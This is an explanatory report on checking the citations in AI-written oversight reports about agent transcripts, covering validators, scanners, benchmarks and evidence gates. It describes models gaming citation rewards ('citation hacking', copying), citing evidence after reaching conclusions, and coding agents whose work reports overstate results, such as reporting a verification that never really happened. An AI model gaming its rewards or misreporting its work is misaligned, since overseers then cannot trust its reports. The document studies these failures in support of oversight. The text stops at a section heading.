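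Rajpurohit and colleagues state that the validator does not check whether a passage supports its sentence, whether a note concerns the right company, or whether the answer covers the whole question. When they asked how NVIDIA's revenue and margins had changed in the last quarter, the answer had all three problems but passed validation on the first attempt. Its figures came from a sample file about AMD, and it never mentioned margins. It also cited passage P2 for a statement that was in another passage. The researchers suspect that the prompt and the displayed list of sources numbered the passages differently.

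The same design could work for transcripts. A script could count passed and skipped tests and write the counts into a note. The validator would then reject a report of "40 passed", but it would accept "All tests passed [N1]" because that sentence contains no number and N1 exists.

A further experiment tested automatic checks when the evidence itself contains an error. The researchers took 60 questions about company filings and changed one figure in each relevant passage by between 18 and 27 per cent. Mistral-7B then answered from the altered passages. Checking its answers against those same passages caught 35 per cent of the wrong ones, while checking against the originals caught 77 per cent. When DeepSeek-R1-8B, a reasoning model, answered 40 questions, the same checks caught 68 and 90 per cent. The 77 and 90 per cent results are upper bounds for checking against an independent source, because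 the experiment supplied a passage known to be correct.

For an oversight report, this means the validator should compare claims with the raw evidence. If it compares them with a sub-agent's notes instead, it will repeat the sub-agent's mistakes. With several layers of sub-agents, as in METR's investigation, a claim could match the notes from the layer below and still misdescribe the transcript.

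### Training models to cite

Developers can also train a model to cite better, but they must decide what to reward. WebGPT and GopherCite rewarded human approval. For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues collected about 21,500 comparisons in which people chose between two answers with quotations, and trained a reward model to predict the choices. For GopherCite, Menick and colleagues used about 33,000 rated pairs, and their raters also judged whether the quotation was enough to show that the whole answer was true.

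This worked well by the raters' standard. On explanatory questions, they judged 36 per cent of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported after ordinary fine-tuning. The share rose to 67 per cent with reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the scores its outputs receive, combined with picking the best of 16 answers. But the reward model received only the chosen quotation, not the full document, so it could not directly penalise quotations taken out of context. Menick and co-workers found that their models could select misleading evidence even from authoritative sources. The models also became no more truthful on questions designed to invite common misconceptions.

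More recent systems often use a language model as the judge and reward citations directly. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) argues that citation rewards are necessary because rewarding only a correct final answer lets search agents take shortcuts and hallucinate without penalty. But agents can exploit citation rewards too. If the reward depends on whether the cited documents contain everything needed for the answer, an agent can cite every document it has retrieved. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) calls this "citation hacking" and subtracts a penalty for irrelevant citations.

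Rewarding precision encourages copying, since a sentence copied from the source always has support. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gives this as an example of gaming that its training method can suppress. During training, a language model compares several answers to the same question and writes new scoring criteria, including some that penalise behaviour such as verbatim copying. The system also had a separate citation reward, but one training run performed about the same when continued with or without it. The broader criteria seem to have produced most of the improvement.

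An agent can also cite real evidence without using it. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang et al., 2025) describes agents that search for information and then reason as if they had never read the results. Its training method gives a reward of +1 when a step has the right format and cites only identifiers that exist, and −1 otherwise. An agent could satisfy this by citing any real identifier, so another reward tests whether the agent responds to what the evidence says. The software degrades a passage that the agent has called helpful, and the agent earns more if its estimate of the passage's helpfulness falls. An overseer could adapt the test by altering a cited line and checking whether the analysis agent's verdict changes.

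Ordinary training may encourage bad citations even when nobody intends to reward citations. Naboulsi compared raw language models with versions trained further to be useful assistants. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the trained versions but not in most of the raw ones. An evaluator that saw only surface features of the citations, not whether the sources existed, preferred the trained versions' output 86 per cent of the time, mainly because it contained more citations. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a measure while doing worse at its real purpose, is a possible but unproven explanation. The trained models may simply have been following the instruction to cite.

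Checking whether sources exist would remove the reward for inventing them, but the judge that decides whether sources support the claims would still influence what the model learns. Leung and co-workers warn that a lenient judge teaches a model to exploit its leniency, while an overly strict one may teach it to hedge or cite less. An analysis agent trained against a strict judge could learn to fill its reports with claims such as "The agent issued a command", which always pass but give the overseer almost no information.

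## How often do AI systems invent citations or cite sources that do not support them?

A citation can fail in four ways. The table illustrates them with the constructed log, which now has six lines.

| Failure | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | The report cites line 9 | Look for line 9 |
| The source exists, but the report misquotes or misdescribes it | The report quotes line 3 as "40 passed" | Compare the wording |
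| The source is real but does not support the claim | "All tests passed before deployment", citing line 3 | Read the claim against the source |
| The source supports the claim but played no part in producing it | The analysis agent assumes that the deployment worked, writes this down, and only then finds line 5 to cite | Change line 5 and see whether the claim changes |

Published failure rates range from well under 1 per cent to more than half, largely because studies count different kinds of failure. Nearly all the figures come from scientific papers, court filings and web research, so they apply to oversight reports only by inference.

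### Invented references in scientific papers

Invented references are the easiest failure to count because a search can usually show whether a paper exists. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) lists 100 confirmed invented references in just over 50 papers, each of which had passed at least three reviewers.

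The software looks up each reference on the web and in academic databases, and flags any that it cannot find or that only partly match a real paper (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). A member of the company's staff checked every flag. This manual check matters because the software raises false alarms about archival documents and unpublished works that are not online.

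Some of the confirmed cases are citations of real papers with the wrong details. Roughly a tenth of the published examples have the title of an existing paper, and one of these keeps the first author but replaces all the others. Shmatko and colleagues count such references as hallucinated because people rarely make this kind of mistake, but a reader who searched for the title would find the paper. These references belong under the second failure in the table.

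The NeurIPS board replied that even if 1.1 per cent of papers had such references, the papers' content was not necessarily invalid. An author might have given a language model a partial description of a real source and asked it to format the reference. Something like this may have happened with at least one listed paper, whose authors said that a mistake had occurred in generating the reference and supplied a real paper with the same first author but a different title.

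GPTZero had earlier confirmed 50 cases in submissions to another large conference, ICLR 2026, after scanning 300 of about 20,000. The conference's chairs did their own screening with a system that extracted references from submissions and looked for them in several bibliographic databases and on the web (ICLR, 2026). The system had a "significant false positive rate", partly because authors had translated the titles of foreign-language papers into English, so at least three people reviewed each paper with flagged references. The chairs rejected every paper with a confirmed case and gave authors a way to appeal.

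ICLR rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions without full review for all violations of its rules combined, so at most 4 per cent of submissions were rejected for invented references. ACL, a conference on language technology, found non-existent references in more than 100 papers it had already accepted for 2026, and rejected them. Like ICLR, it flagged papers automatically and had people confirm the problems.

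Counts of confirmed cases depend on how many papers someone checks and how strictly. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates a rate per reference, based on a search for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four archives. Some real references fail to match because of formatting errors or gaps in the databases, so the paper uses the failure rate from before language models were common as a baseline and attributes only the excess to AI.

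By August 2025 the excess was 0.21 per cent of references in bioRxiv, 0.27 per cent in PubMed Central, 0.39 per cent in arXiv and 1.91 per cent in SSRN, an archive for the social sciences, law and humanities. If the trend continued to the end of the year, these archives gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. This is probably an underestimate and, unlike GPTZero's count, it excludes real titles with false authors.

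These averages include the many references that people found without AI. In experiments from 2023 to 2025 that Zhao and colleagues cite, between 19.9 and 91.4 per cent of the references that models gave when asked directly were invented. Many invented references also get through ordinary review. Zhao and colleagues estimate that arXiv's moderators missed 78.8 per cent of those submitted to the site. In a sample of bioRxiv preprints, 85.3 per cent were still there when a journal published the paper.

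*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked 69,557 citations from ten models and found that the models invented citations only when the prompt asked for them. The 3,030 answers to prompts that did not ask for citations contained no formal ones. A citation requirement also asks for citations, but an analysis agent can normally consult the record instead of citing from memory. The risk would presumably return if a sub-agent passed up only a summary and the agent above it had to supply quotations.

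### Invented and misdescribed court cases

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions about material that generative AI invented. It includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party relied on invented material; an opponent's allegation is not enough. In some of the included decisions, the use of AI remained unconfirmed.

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases of such hallucinations by 23 November 2026. The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. Delays in recording cases may also contribute, because a case can enter the database only after a court has ruled and someone has found the decision.

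This method should produce few false alarms because a judge has considered each case. But it misses every invented citation that no court noticed, and it cannot give a rate without the total number of AI-assisted filings. Charlotin thinks the number of cases is not large, all things considered.

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, from 2023. Two lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six decisions invented by ChatGPT. When the court and opposing counsel challenged the citations, the two lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. For the same reason, an overseer who doubts a citation should get the evidence from the stored record rather than from the analysis agent.

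Courts also encounter the second and third failures. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) found that invented citations were the most common type of error up to December 2025, but misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent. Invented citations may rank first partly because they are easier to notice. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) explains that a free lookup tool can show that a case does not exist, but someone has to read a real case carefully to find out that it does not support the point.

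*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which the defendants told the court that a brief contained invented quotations and legal propositions. The lawyer responsible admitted using an AI tool without verifying the citations and filed a new version the next day. The new version removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. An analysis agent could similarly paraphrase its sources to get past a program that checks only quotations, so the program must also reject claims that have no quotation.

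### Real sources that do not support the claim

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues, citations fully supported only about half of the sentences from commercial AI search engines. Legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 per cent in a 2025 audit by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*.

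*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) reports the 14-model test that Leung and colleagues cite. The models researched 130 questions on the web and wrote reports with links. A program split the reports into sentences, paired each sentence with its links and fetched the pages. The researchers measured how often the link worked, how often the page was on topic, and how often it supported the facts in the sentence. A language model made the last two judgements, and the researchers calibrated its factual verdicts by reviewing 50 to 100 of them by hand.

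| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Someone who clicked on a few links and skimmed the pages would probably be reassured. Newer versions were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did worse on factual support than the versions before them, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better than Sonnet 4.5. All of these models now have successors, so the exact percentages are dated.

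The judge's errors could account for some of the apparent failures. Suppose it wrongly rejected 18 per cent of good citations and accepted 14 per cent of bad ones, close to what Leung and colleagues found for some judges. A measured score of 77 per cent would then correspond to a true rate of about 92 per cent, but a measured 48 per cent would still mean that only about half of the citations were good. The parsing may also have lowered the scores, because it counted a link at the end of a passage as the citation for every uncited sentence before it, including any that the link was not meant to support.

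The researchers also varied how many tool calls two of the models could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, factual support fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant more than 92 per cent of the time. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many sources. If so, analysis agents may have the same problem, since they may have to combine evidence from millions of tokens, but this prediction is based on only two models.

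Other recent audits found fewer unsupported claims. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on AI search, reports that Xu and colleagues classified about 11 per cent of 98,020 claims as insufficiently supported. They scored individual claims, whereas Onweller and co-workers scored whole sentences, which can fail because of one wrong detail. This probably explains part of the gap, though the systems and questions also differed.

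*OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked both whether citations existed and whether they supported their claims. Agents working on unsolved biomedical questions produced 4,863 citations, of which only about 35, or 0.7 per cent, had invented identifiers. Of the citations that existed, 15.9 per cent did not support their claims. A check for existence alone would have missed more than twenty bad citations for each one it caught. The 15.9 per cent may be too high, because the judge read only titles and abstracts and could have rejected claims that the full papers support. The judge, GLM-5.1, was also one of the models under test. It invented far more identifiers than the others, mostly for clinical trials that it cited from its training knowledge instead of looking them up.

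Research agents can also cite real papers unrelated to their subject. *BizSage* (2026) checked the references in twenty literature surveys from each of several systems. InternAgent-1.5's surveys had only five invented references, but about 40 per cent of their real ones came from unrelated fields. The developers of a competing system made this comparison, and they report no invented references among their own system's 894.

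When several agents write a report together, a correct citation can become incorrect before it reaches the final text. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced citation errors through three open research systems in which an orchestrator, the agent in charge, combines the work of others. Agents hallucinated at every stage in the system with smaller models, while the main problem in the two with stronger models was citation errors by the orchestrator. If this also holds for nested analysis agents such as METR's, a program should check citations in the final report even when it has already checked them in each sub-agent's notes.

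### Sources that played no part in the claim

An analysis agent can reach a conclusion first and look for a citation afterwards. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. They define a citation as faithful if it meets three conditions:

- The cited document was among those the model had retrieved.
- The document supports the statement.
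- The document had a causal effect on the statement.

Citations that a separate search adds after the answer is complete fail the third condition by design. These may still be good evidence, as the comparison by Saxena and colleagues showed. But citing while writing does not guarantee faithfulness either, as an experiment by Wallat and colleagues suggests. They tested Command R+, a model whose developer, Cohere, trained it to answer from documents and cite them:

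1. The model received a question with five passages from Wikipedia and wrote an answer with citations.
2. The researchers took a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage, without any of the facts around it.
3. The model answered the question again with the altered passage among its documents.
4. The researchers counted how often the model now cited the altered passage for the same phrase.

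The model cited the altered passage in 116 of 936 cases (12 per cent) when the passage was chosen at random. It did so in 57 per cent of cases when it had earlier predicted that the passage was relevant but had not cited it, and in 55 per cent when it had cited the passage for something else. A bare phrase supports very little, so the researchers conclude that the model often matched words in the documents to an answer it already had.

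The experiment does not prove this, because the model read the altered passage before it wrote the second answer, and the added phrase could have influenced that answer. Wallat and co-workers acknowledge that their test assumes the insertion leaves the model's internal process unchanged, and that confirming this would require looking inside the model. They tested only one model, from 2024, and only very short phrases. Their 57 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of how many citations in current reports are unfaithful.

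For many claims, an overseer doesn't need to know how the analysis agent found the evidence. A claim that 38 tests passed in one module is supported if the cited lines show the command and its output, even if the agent guessed first. The analysis agent's process matters more for a judgement that no single line can establish, such as "The agent did not intend to deceive anyone". An analysis agent that expected innocent behaviour could search a long transcript for three innocent remarks and cite them accurately, without weighing the messages that suggested deception. The overseer might then assume that the three genuine quotations came from a balanced reading.

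Whether the agent added its citations afterwards also matters when the overseer uses a checked sample to decide how far to trust the rest of a report. If it did, even good citations are weak evidence of careful reading. Two partial remedies are to ask a second agent for evidence against the conclusion and to alter the cited lines, as in the test adapted from Ma and colleagues.

### What carries over to transcripts

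Software can search all of a complete stored transcript, so string matching should catch almost all invented quotations in oversight reports. This follows from how the check works, and the audits of papers and web research did not measure it. Invented references are harder to confirm because no database contains every scientific paper or court decision, so a source may exist even when a search fails to find it. Web pages also disappear. In a study by Allaham and Diakopoulos, mentioned in the survey of AI search, 27.1 per cent of the cited addresses returned no text because the pages were inaccessible, gone or not textual.

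Matching does not help with the third and fourth failures, and rates from other fields are a poor guide to how common these will be. Analysis agents may do better than web research agents because they can quote short log lines instead of summarising long articles. They may also do worse because a transcript can contain hundreds of nearly identical outputs, and human reviewers have less background knowledge for noticing mistakes.

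Alfaqeeh and colleagues provide the closest evidence. They hand-labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 AI-written papers. The papers came from a benchmark in which nine AI agents each tried to write papers on fifteen open research problems, with the files from every run released. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's own files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. A program that only checked whether a number appeared somewhere in the files would have accepted 87 to 95 per cent of these misattributed numbers.

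The same could easily happen in an oversight report. An agent may run its tests dozens of times, and the analysis agent may cite "38 passed" from a run before a change as evidence that the tests passed after it. Because the quotation would match the record exactly, a citation should identify the run and step as well as the text, and the checker should compare these with the claim.

Alfaqeeh and co-workers built a checker of this kind for numbers, which uses the words around a number to decide which result it should come from. Human annotators could trace 78 of the 85 claims it certified. But it certified only 23 per cent of all the claims, and most of the rest were also traceable, so an overseer should have a person check uncertified claims rather than take the lack of certification as evidence of an error. A language model given the same evidence recognised more of the traceable claims but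 accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

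## How well do current tools link findings about AI agents to their transcripts?

Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker handles only numbers. Most findings about an agent's conduct are in words, for example that it refused a task or changed a test. Several tools now attach transcript references to such findings.

Much of the advice on building these tools comes from the log-analysis guide that AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, METR and other groups published in April 2026, including the recommendation, described earlier, that scanners cite the transcript to reduce false claims. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that much of what the field knows comes from "informal experiments and anecdotal experience". Later experiments on related questions have measured how often scanners agree with people, how often models find the right evidence, and what happens to a report when a program removes its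 unsupported claims.

### What a scanner returns

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) guide *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* takes its examples from Inspect Scout, which AISI built with the developer Meridian Labs. The guide lists some of Scout's ready-made scanners, which look for refusals, signs that a model knows it is being tested, and attempts to use unavailable tools.

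The simplest scanners match text. One searches tool outputs for the error "command not found" and returns the message number, the command and the tool. It doesn't interpret the text, so its finding is little more than a citation. Dubois and colleagues first tried text matching to find refusals in transcripts of agents attempting cybersecurity exercises. They searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" and found a few cases, but missed agents that had refused in different words.

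They then used a language model as the scanner, which works as follows:

1. The developer writes a question and defines the possible labels. For refusals there were four: none, partial, indirect and critical.
2. Scout gives the model the transcript, or selected messages from it, and asks for a label and an explanation that cites messages.
3. Scout checks that the response has the expected format, and asks again if it doesn't.
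4. The developer gets a table of labels, explanations and message references to filter, count and compare with human labels.

One of the guide's sample outputs has the label "partial" and the explanation "Agent initially refused at M3 but continued at M7", where M3 and M7 are messages. An overseer can open both messages and check the label in about a minute. The automatic check in step 3 covers only the format, so it would not catch a wrong message number.

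### Do scanners agree with people?

Dubois and colleagues advise testing a scanner against human labels before relying on it. The sample should include examples of every label, uncertain cases, and transcripts in which the scanner found nothing, because otherwise the test cannot reveal what the scanner missed. Ideally, the people who label the sample do not see the scanner's answers.

In the guide's own example, a researcher labelled 400 transcripts for refusals, and the scanner's labels matched the researcher's almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.998 out of 1. F1 combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with sensitivity (the share of real cases that the scanner flags). The example mainly illustrates the procedure, and Dubois and colleagues describe refusals as relatively objective.

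Scanners did much worse on harder questions. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built Scout scanners for four flaws that can make an agent's test results misleading. They developed the scanners on one set of transcripts, then ran them unchanged on another set with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Human reviewers checked 742 of the results. The table gives the resulting estimates for all the scanned transcripts.

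| Flaw | GPT-5.4: real cases flagged | GPT-5.4: flags that were right | Sonnet 4.6: real cases flagged | Sonnet 4.6: flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could find the answer | 70% | 39% | 42% | 62% |
| The required answer format was unclear | 25% | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| The agent could pass by guessing | 93% | 62% | 44% | 69% |
| A tool or the environment was broken | 74% | 16% | 17% | 12% |

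Message references made some of the correct findings easy to check. One task told the agent to run three scripts and report the labels in the final plot. The scanner cited messages 16 and 17, in which the agent opened the plotting script and found the labels written in the code. A reviewer could confirm this from those two messages and gave the flaw the highest severity grade. The scanner also reported that the agent had never run the scripts, which takes more than two messages to confirm.

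The wrong findings could also cite real events. CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, deliberately leaves software packages uninstalled because setting up the environment is part of the test. GPT-5.4 often labelled the resulting difficulties as tool failures. A failed command in the transcript would seem to support that label. An overseer who checked only the cited message would probably make the same mistake, because recognizing that the label is wrong requires knowing the benchmark's design.

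These figures are uncertain for several reasons. The reviewers could see the scanners' output while grading, which may have biased their grades towards it. They also disagreed about some cases, and Mohl and colleagues made little effort to tune the scanners. Above all, the reviewers confirmed few real cases. They found only ten tool failures, so the 74 per cent for GPT-5.4 has a confidence interval from 42 to 100 per cent. The researchers calculate that a usable estimate of sensitivity needs about 100 confirmed cases. If one transcript in ten had the flaw, people would have to read about 1,000 transcripts to find that many, and serious misconduct may be much rarer.

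Mohl and colleagues scored the labels but not the citations, so the results do not show how often a scanner cited the wrong message or whether requiring citations made the labels more accurate.

### From single findings to a whole run

A scanner usually answers one question about a transcript. Transect, the package that Pilditch and colleagues published in October 2026, builds on Scout to combine the answers to many questions in one report on a long run. It has five stages:

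1. **Ingest** converts the log to a common format and numbers the model outputs, each of which counts as one turn.
2. **Select** picks the task and one or more attempts at it.
3. **Scan** runs two kinds of scanner. Structural scanners extract recorded facts, such as token counts and messages from human operators, without using a language model. Judged scanners ask language models to label what the agent was doing.
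4. **Store** puts the results in tables.
5. **Render** produces a report with a timeline, in which a reader can follow each label or event back to its source turns.

The package's developers tried this on the 13-million-token run described earlier, in which an agent and its sub-agents wrote a research paper. The timeline showed that only two of the main agent's 580 outputs had "hypothesising" as their main activity, which a person reading individual messages could easily miss. Because the labels link back to the turns, the developers could see that both times the agent was planning theoretical results for a method it had already proposed, and handed the work to a sub-agent.

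The agent may have formed hypotheses more often than the scanner recorded. Each output received only one label, so the scanner may have missed ideas that came up during other work. A link lets a reviewer check the cases a scanner found but doesn't help them find the ones it missed.

A link can also mislead readers about how much of the transcript the judging model read. Transect's built-in scanner for phases of work gives the model excerpts of at most 300 characters from a turn's message and from its reasoning. Some turns are not judged directly and inherit a label from an earlier turn. The tables identify these turns, but a reader who follows a label to a full page of transcript might assume that the model had read the whole page. The two activity timelines in the demonstration came from custom scanners that read each output in full.

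Sub-agents pose a larger problem, because they generated 89 per cent of the run's tokens. By default, Transect labels a sub-agent by the instructions it received. If the main agent asked for a literature survey and the sub-agent fixed code instead, the label would still be "literature survey". The citation would lead to a real instruction, but that instruction is poor evidence of what the sub-agent did.

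Tracing how agents shared files raised a similar difficulty. A structural scanner found 922 instances of one agent session reading a file that another had written. For 558 of them, neither fixed rules nor a language model could identify the purpose of the read. In one of the clearer cases, a sub-agent was told to fix nine problems raised in a review of the draft paper, and then opened that review. The record shows that it opened the file, but a reviewer would have to inspect the later edits to learn whether it fixed the problems.

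Pilditch and colleagues designed the links in response to their own warning about unverifiable claims. They also worry about the choices an analyst makes, such as which model judges, what the categories are and how much text counts as one unit. Different reasonable choices can produce different findings, so Transect stores its judging settings and definitions for others to inspect. So far, the researchers have argued for the design more than they have tested it. They did not compare the labels with independent human ones, and they give no estimate of how much time reviewers would save by using the report or how many problems they would miss.

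Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, is more interactive than Transect, which applies one saved analysis to many runs. Docent's users explore a collection of transcripts with the help of a language model. Mohl and colleagues describe how researchers comparing agents across 21,730 runs used Docent and discovered that one agent's setup leaked test data. This example shows that such a tool can find a serious fault in a collection too large for anyone to read in full, but it does not show how many faults the tool missed.

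### Can models find the right evidence?

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, scored the evidence itself. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, asks a model to find decisions that a user would want to check and to point to the relevant evidence. It has 300 instances in three equal parts:

- **SpecGAP** removes requirements from the description of a software project. The model must find the behaviour in the code that the description no longer covers.
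- **SilentSwap** changes five documented behaviours in a project's code in ways that the existing tests do not catch. The model must find the changes.
- **FeedbackTrace** uses real sessions between people and coding agents, cut off just before the user objected to something. The model must identify the decision that drew the objection.

Only FeedbackTrace uses transcripts, so it is the closest to an overseer's task.

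Eight models attempted the benchmark twice, once with the original material and once with the help of an "Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph". Ordinary software builds this graph without a language model. It first splits a transcript into units, such as a paragraph from the agent or a tool call with its result, and keeps each unit's text and location. It then groups the units into activities, each made up of a demand, the agent's action and the response. Finally, it groups the activities by task and presents them in order for the model to judge.

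In the constructed log from earlier, the demand would be "run the full test suite", the action the command that tested one module, and the response "38 passed, 2 skipped". Checking each claim in the report did not reveal that the agent had ignored part of its instruction, but the mismatch is easy to see when the instruction is shown next to the action.

All eight models located evidence better with the graph on all three parts. On FeedbackTrace, Sun and colleagues counted how often a model cited at least one unit of the evidence that human reviewers had approved. The models did so in 34 to 55 per cent of sessions without the graph and 37 to 61 per cent with it. This test is lenient because one correct unit is enough, yet even the best models failed it in 39 per cent of sessions.

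The models did worse on longer sessions. The researchers divided the sessions into three groups by length and averaged the results of three models. Without the graph, the models found relevant evidence in 67 per cent of the shortest sessions and 42 per cent of the longest. With the graph, they found it in 53 per cent of the longest. The groups may differ in more than length, which could explain part of the decline. Even in the longest group, the typical session had only about 86,000 tokens, a tiny fraction of the run that Transect analysed.

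A model can also find most of the important decisions by flagging nearly everything. In a separate test, the researchers mixed 50 sessions that contained a decision worth raising with 50 that did not. With the graph, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94 per cent of the first group and 84 per cent of the second. GLM-5.3 flagged only 16 per cent of the second group, but it also flagged only 54 per cent of the first. An overseer choosing between them would get either many needless checks or many missed decisions. Both models did better on both measures with the graph than without it.

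### What an evidence gate removes

If tools often produce unsupported findings, a program could remove them before the overseer sees the report. Konate, Akewar and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of evidence gate in *REPORT-OPS*, using reports about supercomputer operations. These reports draw on monitoring systems, incident reports and staff discussions instead of agent transcripts, but the task of writing a supported account from scattered logs is similar.

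The REPORT-OPS gate is much stricter than the validator that Rajpurohit and colleagues built for financial questions, which checked only identifiers and numbers. It has written requirements for each kind of claim. A record must concern the right system, measure, unit and period, and come from a source with enough authority. The software marks each required piece of evidence as present, missing, invalid, conflicting or unavailable. If a search times out, the software marks the evidence as unavailable and may not conclude that nothing happened.

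The gate then keeps supported claims in the report and requires uncertain ones to include their limits. A claim that the evidence contradicts may appear only as a rejected alternative. The gate removes unsupported claims. For example, one question asked which user was responsible for a faulty program that had caused an outage. The incident records identified the type of program but contained no username, so the correct response was that the evidence did not identify the user.

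Konate and colleagues tested the system with three language models on 68 questions. The gate raised the share of claims with valid support from 40.58 to 90.06 per cent. In a simpler system that retrieved records by topic, checking answers afterwards without these detailed requirements raised the share only from 23.55 to 25.61 per cent.

The researchers do not report how many claims the gate removed. If it had only deleted claims and had kept every supported one, it would have had to delete about 55 of every 100 to raise support from 41 to 90 per cent. The real number may well be lower, because an inference with a suitable qualification also counted as supported.

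The researchers also did not measure completeness directly. The closest measure is the share of reports that two judge models scored at 80 or more out of 100, using a list of facts each report should contain. This share was 70.42 per cent without the gate and 68.63 per cent with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gate therefore seems to have removed little of the required information. But a report could still score 80 with facts missing, and the list covered only facts the researchers had thought of in advance, while the most important fact in an investigation of an AI agent may be one that nobody expected.

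The gate also did little to make the system disclose that evidence was incomplete. For 13 of the 68 questions, the right response was to qualify the answer or withhold it. The system gave an unqualified answer in 77 per cent of these cases with the gate and 82 per cent without it. An overseer could therefore receive a report in which nearly every sentence has support and still not learn that the records are insufficient to answer the question.

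To set up such a gate, experts also have to decide what counts as sufficient evidence for each kind of claim. The requirements for supercomputers would be of little use for claims about agents' conduct. The same expertise shaped both the requirements and the test questions, so the system might do worse on questions from other sources.

### Right evidence, wrong interpretation

REPORT-OPS did much worse when it had to explain why something had happened. On 13 such questions, its explanations were correct about 56 per cent of the time, and only 41 per cent of the reports passed. Konate and colleagues also tested whether the explanations changed when one relevant fact did. For instance, they moved an outage outside the period in question, after which the system should no longer have blamed it. The system made the appropriate change in only 38 per cent of these tests. The exact percentages are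 unreliable with so few questions, but the gap between supported claims and sound explanations is large.

AgentMonBench shows the same gap. With the graph, GPT-5.6 Sol's score for finding the altered lines in SilentSwap rose from 0.464 to 0.671, but its score for understanding what the alterations did stayed at 0.598. On FeedbackTrace, GPT-5.6 Terra found relevant evidence in 58 sessions instead of 54, while its score for identifying the decision fell from 0.513 to 0.508. That drop could easily be chance, but better evidence did not improve understanding in either case.

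Sun and colleagues then traced where three of the models went wrong when they had the graph. In the two code-based parts, 69 to 81 per cent of the failures occurred after the model had received the relevant evidence. On FeedbackTrace, all of them did, partly because the test was designed to give the model the whole session at once. A better search would therefore not have fixed the FeedbackTrace failures.

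The researchers also added a graph-based review to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tried it on five research tasks adapted from real problems. They ran each task once with the review and once without, too few runs to estimate how often the review helps. In one task, the agent had to confirm that a program could connect to an outside service. Without the review, it ran four checks, all of which passed, and reported that the verification had succeeded, citing the record. But the checks could pass with a response stored from an earlier request. With the review, the agent looked up where the response had come from, found that the program had made no live requests, and reported that the connection remained unverified.

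## How can a claim with a genuine citation still be false?

A claim can go further than the genuine evidence it cites, as "All tests passed" did in the constructed log. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, looked for such claims in real software work. They call a claim unfaithful if the record contradicts it or it goes beyond what the record establishes, so an unfaithful claim can still be true.

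One study examined the reports that coding agents write about their own work for the developers who assigned it. The agents did not have to cite anything, but the researchers had the transcripts and could see what a citation would have pointed to. An analysis agent describing another agent's work can make the same mistakes found in those reports, and it can also repeat the other agent's mistakes. If it quotes a coding agent's message "Done", it has evidence only that the agent reported finishing.

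### How often reports contain unfaithful claims

Yang and colleagues randomly sampled 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, and took one report from each where possible. They excluded texts that were not work reports or that they could not classify, which left 435 reports. One author compared the claims in each report with the preceding conversation and tool records, and another verified the labels. A claim could count as faithful only if the evidence supported its full scope, the conditions it covered and the version of the work it described. A missing test did not by itself make a claim unfaithful.

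Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24 per cent) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more. The true share in this sample may be higher, because the researchers left claims unresolved when evidence was missing but still counted the reports containing them in the total. The sessions come from public repositories whose developers chose to log their work with agents, so the figure may not apply to private company projects.

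### What the claims got wrong

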